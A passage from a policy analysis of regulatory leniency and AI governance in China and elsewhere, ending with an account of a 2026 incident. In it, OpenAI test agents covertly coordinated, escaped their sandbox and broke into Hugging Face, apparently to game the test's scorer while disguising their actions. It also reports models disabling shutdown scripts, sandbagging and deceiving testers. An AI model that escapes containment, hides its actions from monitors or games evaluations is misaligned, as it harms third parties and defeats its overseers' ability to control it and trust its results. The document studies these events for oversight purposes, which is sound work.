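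For ordinary harms, the warning can be a sensible bargain. The public bears five quarters of damage, and in return the regulator needs smaller fines and doesn't punish companies that made honest mistakes. But suppose the violation also has a 1% chance each quarter of causing an irreversible disaster. Call that chance *h* and the chance of detection *p*. The chance that disaster strikes before the regulator detects anything is:

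*h* / (*h* + *p* − *hp*) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2 − 0.002) = 4.8%

The denominator is the chance that a disaster, a detection or both happen in a given quarter. If both happen in the same quarter, the detection counts as too late. The risk for one company is 4.8%, so if 100 companies did the same thing independently, we should expect about five to have a disaster before their first warning.

The table shows how the risk depends on the odds of detection. The last column applies to a company that ignores its warning and continues until the regulator catches it again at the same odds.

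| Chance of detection per quarter | Average time to detection | Fine needed to deter in advance | Disaster before first detection | Disaster before second detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | CNY20 million | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 15 months | CNY50 million | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 5 years | CNY200 million | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| 2% | 12½ years | CNY500 million | 33.6% | 55.9% |
| 1% | 25 years | CNY1 billion | 50.3% | 75.3% |

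When the regulator is as likely to find a violation as the violation is to cause a disaster, the odds that the disaster comes first are about even. Alibaba's and Trip.com's exclusive deals each ran for roughly five years before the first known official warning, which corresponds to the 5% row. These were notorious cases, so the typical delay may well be shorter, but a danger that takes that long to find has a one-in-six chance of causing a disaster before the regulator finds it.

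The formula doesn't include the size of the fine. If a company doesn't expect punishment, a fine of CNY1 billion on the day of detection leaves the risk at 4.8%, the same as a warning letter that the company obeys. A harsh fine reduces the risk only if companies know about it beforehand, believe it will be imposed and decide not to start the violation. A crackdown after years of tolerance comes too late to prevent earlier violations, although it may deter later ones.

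Better detection helps under both policies because it shortens the time before a warning and lowers the fine needed to deter companies from starting. Watching a company more closely after a warning also helps, but less. If the company continues after the warning, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 50% at that point lowers the risk of disaster before the second detection from 9.4% to 6.7%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the period before the first detection. Cure periods in some AI laws have the same limitation, since they start only once the regulator has found the violation.

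The example treats *h* as known and constant. Regulators rarely know the chance of a disaster, particularly for a new technology, and it may grow as a company expands. Small accidents may also reveal a danger early, so *p* will be higher for a practice that causes many minor injuries before a major one than for a practice that looks harmless until it fails completely. Pollution can usually be detected early, because monitors can measure it and people can often see or smell it.

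### Harm that no fine can repay

A company's ability to pay also limits how much liability can deter it. Suppose the disaster would cost the public CNY100 billion, but the company is worth only CNY500 million. With a 1% chance of disaster each quarter, the public's expected loss is CNY1 billion a quarter. The company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is CNY5 million a quarter, less than the CNY10 million it earns by violating. Violating is therefore profitable even if a court would certainly hold the company responsible.

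Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The problem is central to Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares making companies pay for accidents with making them follow safety rules. Shavell identifies four considerations: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

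Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than any official does and has enough money to pay for the harm it causes. The company can then decide which precautions are worthwhile, and courts get involved only after an accident. Liability works badly when the harm exceeds the company's wealth or when the victims can't tell who hurt them. In those cases, a safety rule can require precautions that a company wouldn't take under the threat of a lawsuit alone. Shavell concluded that societies' actual choices between liability and safety rules broadly make sense.

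Safety rules can also fall short, because the regulator may not know enough to write good ones. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, therefore recommends using both rules and liability. A rule can set a minimum that even a company with little to lose must meet, and liability can encourage companies with more to lose to exceed it.

A fine for breaking a safety rule can deter a company when liability doesn't, because the regulator can impose it before a disaster happens. In the example, the company has a 20% chance each quarter of being caught and only a 1% chance of causing the disaster. A fine of just over CNY50 million, which the company can easily afford, would deter it. Warning first gives up much of this advantage because, as under liability, the company pays nothing until something has happened.

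Even immediate fines stop working when detection is poor enough. If the chance of detection is below 2% a quarter, the fine needed to deter the company exceeds the CNY500 million the company is worth, so raising the legal maximum would make no difference. Compulsory insurance could help a little, because an insurer can pay more and has its own reason to check the company's precautions, but few insurers could cover a loss of CNY100 billion.

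The remaining option is to review a practice before the company starts it. If a pre-launch review catches seven in ten dangerous practices, and the rest face the same 20% chance of detection each quarter as before, the risk of disaster before detection falls from 4.8% to about 1.4%. The true benefit is probably smaller. Inspectors are likely to have trouble recognizing the dangers that reviewers miss, so the practices that pass the review may take much longer than average to detect.

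## China's generative AI companies since 2023

China reviews many AI services before they launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or image generator that could influence public opinion. Peer-to-peer lenders had already taken in hundreds of billions of yuan before they faced any similar requirement.

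This makes AI companies less likely to go through the same cycle of tolerance and crackdown, at least over the harms the review covers. Those are mostly banned content, and the CAC has kept enforcing its content rules after launch. It has done much less about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack or evade its operator's control. Chinese officials now write about these dangers in detail but leave most of the precautions to the companies.

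### What the review tests

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The CAC alone had published a draft that April, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, ethnic discrimination and copyright infringement. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. When tested on samples of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and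 no more than 5% of those it should answer. People also check at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable. The company can run these checks itself or hire another firm to do so.

These pass marks suit harms that are common and individually small. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 still passes. That may be reasonable for insults or false claims, but even one usable recipe for a nerve agent would be unacceptable. The 2024 document told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these risks.

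A separate standard covers the data that companies use to train and fine-tune their models. China finalized it in April 2025, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text, so outsiders could not easily tell what had changed from the draft.

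Registrations have grown quickly. Eleven companies had approval two weeks after the Measures took effect, and more than 40 models and applications had been approved by January 2024. China Briefing, a news service for foreign businesses, reports more than 700 registrations by the end of 2025 and another 48 in March 2026 alone. That brings the total to roughly 750 or more by April 2026.

An easier process probably explains part of this growth. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites lawyers who said that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office, without waiting for a license. According to China Briefing, outside firms charge CNY15,000 to CNY80,000 ($2,000 to $11,000) to handle a registration, which is unlikely to pay for weeks of expert testing.

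### What the review leaves out

The Measures apply only to services for the public in China, and only some of those need a review before launch.

| Use of generative AI | Duties under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| Public service in China that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration before launch, then continuing duties on content, data and privacy |
| Other public service in China | The continuing duties only |
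| Service sold only to businesses | None |
| Research, experiments and internal use | None |
| Service offered only outside China | None |

Other laws, including those on data security and crime, still apply to every case in the table. But a company can train a powerful model, use it throughout its own business and sell it to factories without anyone reviewing it under the Measures. Zhang cites Robin Li, founder of the search company Baidu, who said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. Some of the other 200 or so were probably in business or research use, some may have been waiting for approval, and some may have been operating illegally, but the figures don't show how many were in each group.

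The exemption for research and internal use matters most for severe risks, because a model can do damage before its developer launches it, and a pre-launch check comes too late to prevent an accident during testing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes two cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

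It is also unclear how far the Measures cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight. The Measures regulate services, and a company that posts a model online may not be providing a service.

### Zhang's warning about AI

Zhang argued in 2024 that China's leniency toward AI would create a regulatory lag, and that by the time leaders noticed the harm, it might be very hard to reverse. The argument extends her general account of Chinese regulation, in which leaders hear bad news late and then overreact.

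Zhang argues that strict rules would hurt the Chinese government's own projects, because the state not only makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. She thinks American limits on chip exports and China's weak economy in 2023 made officials even more reluctant to regulate strictly. In her view, the changes between the April draft and the final Measures reflect this reluctance.

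| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take suitable steps to improve it |
| Illegal output | Adjust the model within three months to prevent a repeat | No three-month deadline |
| Users who misuse the service | Suspend or end their access | A warning or limits on some functions may be enough |
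| What counts as misuse | Breaking the law, business ethics or social morality | Breaking the law |

Officials and judges across the country then took the final version as a sign that Beijing wanted growth. In November 2023, for example, the Beijing Internet Court held that a person could own the copyright in an AI-generated image, and the judge explained that protecting such images would encourage people to use AI. Zhang found that no one had yet used the new AI rules to hold a company responsible for an infringement.

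Chinese companies were competing hard and giving safety a low priority, and the assessments mainly covered content. If something went wrong, Zhang expected the government to act forcefully but late, as she says it did with Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market.

These comparisons are better evidence of delay than of irreversible harm. All three crises did great harm, but China restored its power supply and lifted its lockdowns. Zhang doesn't describe an AI accident that would be harder to undo. The leading Chinese models she discusses were about as capable as GPT-3.5, which was probably too weak to cause a disaster. Chinese models have since become far more capable, so her argument is more pressing now.

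### How her premises have held up

Beijing still appears to put growth first. China Briefing reports that China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favor of pilot projects, standards and narrower rules. In August 2026, however, a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that research into broader legislation was speeding up. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released that September under the CAC's guidance, calls innovation the first priority. It also retains the phrase "inclusive and prudent" and promises new technology room for error and correction.

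Since September 2025, however, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified over the past year, driven by the labeling rules and new rules for particular sectors. Zhang's description of a permissive regulator is now much more accurate for dangerous capabilities than for content.

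Her criticism that official safety work ignored severe risks is out of date, because three versions of the TC260 framework have covered those risks in growing detail.

| Version | What it added on severe risks |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | AI might gain outside resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; a principle of preventing loss of control |
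| 3.0, September 2026 | AI that improves itself; models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or resist shutdown; cyberattacks that AI agents start on their own |

The account of version 2.0 draws on The Straits Times' report and a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), which describes that version as adding a way to grade AI risks. Version 3.0 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and attacked real systems. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines telling developers to better detect and stop improper behavior by agents, and to leave final decisions to the user.

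All this is guidance. The framework contains no penalties, and companies can register a chatbot without passing a test for deception or cyberattacks. In July 2026 TC260 published a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five risk levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". Zhang had noticed that AI rules from Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2022 required assessments of high-risk AI without explaining how to identify it, and the draft would fill that gap. Such standards are usually voluntary, but China Briefing points out that regulators often use them to judge whether a company has obeyed binding laws. Regulators could later use the levels to decide which applications need stricter review.

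The premise that leaders learn of dangers late now looks weaker, because China's top leaders must already be aware of the general danger from AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said at a Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control". In September the minister of state security wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

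Chinese officials may recognize the dangers of AI without knowing which companies pose them. The central bank had identified the dangerous practices in peer-to-peer lending by 2013, but officials still couldn't tell which platforms were using them. Framework 3.0 attributes its examples of models misbehaving to industry reports, so they apparently didn't come from inspections of Chinese companies. The Straits Times notes that China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports. China's standards let developers hire outside assessors and envisage outside researchers testing open models. A company that found something alarming in its own laboratory might therefore be the only one to know.

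No AI disaster in China has shown whether the harm would be reversible, but open-weight models are one reason to think it might not be. When the CAC wanted to stop Didi from growing, it had the app pulled from stores, and that worked because Didi ran the service. If a company publishes a model and someone then discovers that it is good at designing pathogens, removing the download page doesn't delete existing copies. Framework 3.0 warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't update every copy.

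### Does a pre-launch review break the cycle?

The best reply to Zhang is that Chinese regulators learned from the fintech years, when they let anyone open a lending platform and looked for problems afterward. Now the CAC knows who runs each registered AI service, can ask for changes before the public uses it, and can keep it off the market. A company may also worry more about a delayed launch than a fine. App stores help too, and Huawei's now checks whether AI apps have registered.

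This answers much of Zhang's argument about content. A chatbot's answers on politics or sex are easy to sample, and problems usually show up in a large sample. The review is much less useful for a danger that nobody tests for. In the earlier example, a review that caught most dangerous practices cut the risk of a disaster before detection from 4.8% to about 1.4%. If the review doesn't test for the danger, the risk stays at 4.8%.

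The review also happens at one point in time, so a company can register a safe product and later change how it works or where it sends users' data. In 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, which had both offered chatbots to the public for years, of changing where they sent users' data. Some companies skip the review, and the CAC made them one of the first targets of its 2026 campaign.

Still, adding tests to an existing review is easier than creating a new review. If the CAC required companies to test whether new models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, it could collect the results through the review it already runs. To catch accidents like the one at Hugging Face, it would also have to review unreleased models, which would mean reversing the most important exemption in the 2023 Measures.

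### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the best-known actions. The two from 2023 come from Zhang, and one of them predates the Measures.

| Date | Trigger | Harm at issue | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tencent and Ant could have offered ChatGPT in their apps | A foreign chatbot outside China's content controls | Officials told both companies not to offer it |
| Around August 2023 | The Interim Measures were about to take effect | Chatbots without approval | Apple had to remove more than 100 apps from its Chinese store |
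| March 2026 | An unregistered AI service in Wuxi, near Shanghai | Skipping the pre-launch review | Administrative interview |
| April 2026 | Labeling failures in three products of ByteDance, which owns TikTok | Users mistaking AI content for real content | Warnings |
| April to July 2026 | First phase of a national campaign | Unregistered models, weak filtering, poisoned data, missing labels | Action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts |
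| By September 2, 2026 | Second phase of the campaign | False, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to children | Action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's report on seven Chinese AI companies | User data reaching an American company | All seven summoned, two investigated |

The campaign accounts for nearly all of the activity. Li Pingshu (2026), who covered the first phase for the state news site China.com.cn, adds that officials removed more than 6 million pieces of content, 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets. They also opened a channel for public complaints about AI. Poisoned data, one of the campaign's targets, is false or malicious material that someone plants in a model's training data or sources to change its answers.

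Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that more than 5.61 million pieces of content were removed in the second phase. That is fewer than in July, so the two totals are probably separate counts. If so, they add up to about 11.6 million pieces of content and 75,000 accounts.

Most of these cases involved people who used AI to post something, and few involved the companies that built the AI. Liu Junling's (2026) report on the second phase lists accounts that rewrote scenes from classic novels to attract viewers, faked footage of disasters and swapped celebrities' faces into videos. The only group of cases about AI products concerned agents with sexual content or content harmful to children. According to the CAC, companies that refused to correct such problems would face warnings, fines, removal or closure. The regulator was therefore still giving AI services a chance to fix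 a violation before penalizing them.

Chinese officials often use campaigns, but this one doesn't look like the start of another crackdown on the industry. Officials announced its phases in advance, told platforms to inspect themselves and gave advice along the way. In Zhejiang, they drew up separate compliance guidance for each major platform. None of the large AI companies lost a major product or received a publicly reported record fine. The totals show that officials are willing to act often, but not whether violations became less common.

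### The summoning of the seven labs

The most serious case began on September 10, 2026, when the American company Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese AI companies of using its Claude models without permission. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

Anthropic said the companies had relayed their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts without telling its users.

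| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | about 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | – |
| Xiaomi | just over 400,000 | – |

The CAC summoned all seven companies and soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. One of its reporters said those two companies drew attention because of the examples in Anthropic's report. According to Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to find out how bad the leak was. The officials feared that users' requests had exposed sensitive military, police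 and business information to the United States.

As of September 22, the investigation was open, the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome seems to have become public since. If regulators find a serious violation of the Personal Information Protection Law, they can base the fine on the company's revenue, as they did with Didi.

Alibaba's alleged use of Claude was more than six times Moonshot's, but Chinese regulators did not focus on it. This suggests that they cared much more about where users' data went than about whether a company had copied an American model. The Chinese government had rejected similar American accusations of copying as groundless the day before Anthropic's report came out.

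Most of the alleged conduct took place between May and July, so the CAC intervened within about five months of its start, compared with five years or more for Alibaba's exclusive deals. But the CAC apparently learned of it from a foreign competitor that could see the incoming traffic. If the companies had sent the data to a provider that did not disclose it, the practice might have continued much longer.

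The summons also affected companies outside the investigation. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other AI companies began auditing themselves. If those audits led them to stop sending data abroad, the meetings may have changed behavior well before any penalty, as pollution interviews seem to have done in neighboring cities.

### Why no known case concerns a dangerous capability

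These actions dealt with content, labels, registration and data. None punished a company because its model could help build a weapon, attack computers or escape control. The clearest example is Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model got around a test environment's restrictions in August. A month later the company was under investigation, but for what had happened to its users' data.

The first phase of the campaign came closest. One of its targets was weak safety controls on AI platforms, which may have led local officials to press companies about malware. Li Pingshu's report praises MiniMax for detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. But the published results don't separate malware cases from failures to filter banned content.

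The lack of public cases is weak evidence that officials have ignored dangerous AI capabilities. These capabilities have emerged recently, and a company whose model has them may not have broken any Chinese rule. The security services might also handle the worst cases in secret, and regulators often send warnings they don't publish.

The public enforcement record is better evidence about what companies can expect. A developer deciding how much to spend on testing can point to thousands of cases in which officials acted over content and none in which they acted over a dangerous capability. Competition encourages it to spend less, and neither the law nor the record gives it much reason to spend more. Leniency in practice worked the same way in e-commerce, where companies judged what was safe to do by what regulators had never punished.

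Content enforcement may still reduce AI risk a little. A company that builds filters to block banned political topics can also use them to block questions about explosives, and staff who answer to the CAC every week are easier to reach in an emergency. But filters work on what a model tells its users, so they do much less to stop an agent from breaking into another computer to finish a task.

### Fines for a first violation

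China's legislature made it easier to fine AI companies while local governments were promising to be patient with them. The Interim Measures mostly rely on other laws for penalties. For violations those laws don't cover, officials can warn or criticize a company and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service only if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

The Cybersecurity Law of 2017, one of those other laws, followed the same order for many violations. An amendment in force since January 1, 2026 changed this. The table compares two of the main rules as they apply to ordinary companies. Operators of critical infrastructure face higher fines.

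| Violation | 2017 text | Text since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting basic network security duties | Order to correct and a warning | The same, and officials may add a fine of CNY10,000 to CNY50,000 |
| The company refuses to correct this, or it harms network security | CNY10,000 to CNY100,000 | CNY50,000 to CNY500,000 |
| It causes serious harm, such as a large data leak | No separate penalty | CNY500,000 to CNY2 million |
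| Failing to stop the spread of banned content | Order to correct and a warning | The same, and officials may add a fine of CNY50,000 to CNY500,000 |
| The company refuses to correct this, or the case is serious | CNY100,000 to CNY500,000 | CNY500,000 to CNY2 million |
| It has especially serious effects | No separate penalty | CNY2 million to CNY10 million |

Under the old text, a company with poor security could usually expect a warning first, unless the lapse had already done harm. Now officials can fine it the first time they catch it. The company in the earlier example, which weighed its chance of detection, can therefore no longer count on avoiding a fine for its first violation, but the fines are small. With a 20% chance of detection each quarter, a CNY50,000 fine costs the company CNY10,000 a quarter on average. That might persuade a small business to update its software, but it won't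 change the plans of a company that spends billions on computing power.

The word "may" also leaves officials free to keep warning first, as the CAC did with AI products in its September results. The amendment added an article confirming that companies can receive the exemptions in the Administrative Penalty Law, including the one for first offenses. In another new article, the law's first on AI, the state promises to support research and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article creates no specific duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the new fines apply mainly to the harms regulators were already pursuing.

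Local policy encourages officials to be lenient. Hangzhou's preference for reminders and Zhejiang's promises to one-person AI companies both came after the amendment took effect. Local leniency and national penalties are compatible in principle, since a city can forgive a start-up's missing label while the CAC fines a large platform for leaking data. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, promises lenient treatment to companies like it, but when officials suspected that DeepSeek users' secrets had reached an American company, the national regulator sent people to its offices within two weeks.

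## AI laws outside China that begin with leniency

AI companies also get some leniency in Europe, South Korea and the United States, most of it written into statutes. These laws use three main designs. A delayed start gives every company time before fines begin. A cure period lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation after the regulator points it out. Rising penalties allow a fine for a first violation and a larger one for a repeat.

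In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. None of five prominent AI laws clearly exposed OpenAI to a fine for the break-in, and California's, which was written for the most powerful models, did not even require OpenAI to report it.

### How each law treats a first violation

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Response to a first violation | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
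| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission can fine at once | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines of at least a year | No fine during the grace period | KRW30 million (about $20,000) |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | 60 days to correct it | $12,000 if the company could have corrected it, $200,000 if not |
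| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | The state can seek a fine at once | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state can seek a fine at once | $1 million per violation |

The EU's AI Act imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, a year before the European Commission could fine them under Article 101. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act but did not change the starting date for these fines. The Act gives companies no automatic right to correct a first violation, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to let officials evaluate its model.

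South Korea combines a grace period with something close to a right to cure. Even after the grace period ends, a company that neglects the law's safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is so low that the order itself, or the publicity around it, will have to provide most of the pressure to comply.

Texas's AI law is the clearest example of a cure period. The attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent another violation. The law mostly bans building AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or crime, so it covers few accidents.

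New York's law comes closest to graduated enforcement, because companies can know in advance that the maximum fine triples after a first violation. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down before signing. Under either version, the higher fine matters only to a company that expects the state to catch it twice.

California's SB 53 is lenient in how little it requires, though it has no cure period. According to the California Assembly's analysis, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks (those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but the bill sets no particular standards. A company mainly has to publish a safety plan and follow it.

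Enforcing a company's own promises can lead to disputes about what it promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's safety plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the plan but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". A vague plan is legally safer for the company that wrote it, so the law gives companies an incentive to write vague plans.

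The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws but has not removed California's SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, counts Illinois as a third state with a law on the most powerful models. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) still treated SB 53 as a law California was putting into practice.

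### What companies did with 30 days to comply

These AI laws are too new to show how companies respond to a cure period, but California's earlier consumer privacy law also had one. From July 2020, the state's attorney general could enforce that law only after giving a company 30 days to correct the violation. In July 2021, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the companies his office had notified corrected the problem in time. The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation.

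At least three-quarters of these companies therefore complied after a warning. The famous Chinese cases lack a figure like this, but it has limits. Bonta's office chose whom to notify, and many privacy violations, such as a missing opt-out link, are visible on a website and easy to fix. The figure also leaves out companies whose violations went unnoticed.

In November 2020, California voters approved a ballot measure that abolished the automatic right to fix violations after notice, starting in January 2023. The objection was that a company could ignore the law until a letter came and then comply at no extra cost. Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, had backed a 2019 bill to repeal the right, and his office called it a "free pass". The vote came eight months before Bonta published his figure, so voters were not reacting to a poor response rate.

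Regulators can still give a company time to correct a violation, but they now decide case by case, considering whether it acted deliberately and what it has done to fix the problem. This allows leniency for honest mistakes without guaranteeing it for every first violation. The cosmetics retailer Sephora had 30 days to correct its violations, did not do so, and paid $1.2 million in 2022.

A company can add a missing link in an afternoon, and its customers are then mostly as well off as if the link had always been there. The break-in at Hugging Face is a much better guide to how warnings might work for a dangerous AI practice.

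### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was meant to be sealed, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold to the public, was also involved.

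Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents with no legitimate way to finish looked for ways to cheat.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

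Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face and OpenAI say they were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained by cheating. If METR is right, hundreds of agents were trying to make cheating look legitimate, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests to judge whether a model is safe. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent successfully disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale.

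### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The table follows OpenAI's report, except for the detail about the FBI, which comes from a letter by 15 state attorneys general that the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) sent to the company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages | – |
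| Around May 26 | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw both the messages and the internet access |
| June 27 | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | An alert reached on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests | Incident responders, but their leaders did not understand the significance of the messages |
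| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | – |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which told the FBI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the breach without naming OpenAI | The public |
| July 19 to 20 | An alert led OpenAI to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI, which then contacted Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI said its models were responsible | The public |

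When Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. According to KQED, the company described more than 17,000 automated actions and said they matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report instead says that the company's own alert on July 19 revealed agents misbehaving inside its systems, and that a comparison of stolen credentials the next day tied them to Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both accounts the company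 did not know its agents had attacked anyone until a week after the attack ended.

The earlier signs matter more. Someone at OpenAI noticed at about the time agents first reached the internet, 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, staff traced suspicious activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken over that service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests within two days, but the agents found another weakness. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

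The delay lasted weeks, compared with years for China's peer-to-peer lending regulators. The people who understood the warning signs worked for the same company as those who could have stopped the test, but the information still didn't reach anyone who would act on it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its most drastic changes in the five days after it linked the breach to its agents. On July 20 it blocked the test and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By July 23 it had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model and related models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model.

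Its report of August 26 describes slower repairs. OpenAI had long used software to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but mainly for agents that write code for its staff. It has now extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

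OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one on June 27 and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule may be more valuable, because it makes staff stop by default when they are unsure.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that these repairs work. METR's investigators did not examine the repairs, the warning signs from May, or how OpenAI handled its own inquiry. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices at its invitation and mostly studied the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

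METR also discloses a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. METR says this influenced judgment calls during editing but that it stands by its findings. Because the conflict gave METR a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI, the criticism it did publish is more credible than its silence on any point.

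### What the authorities did

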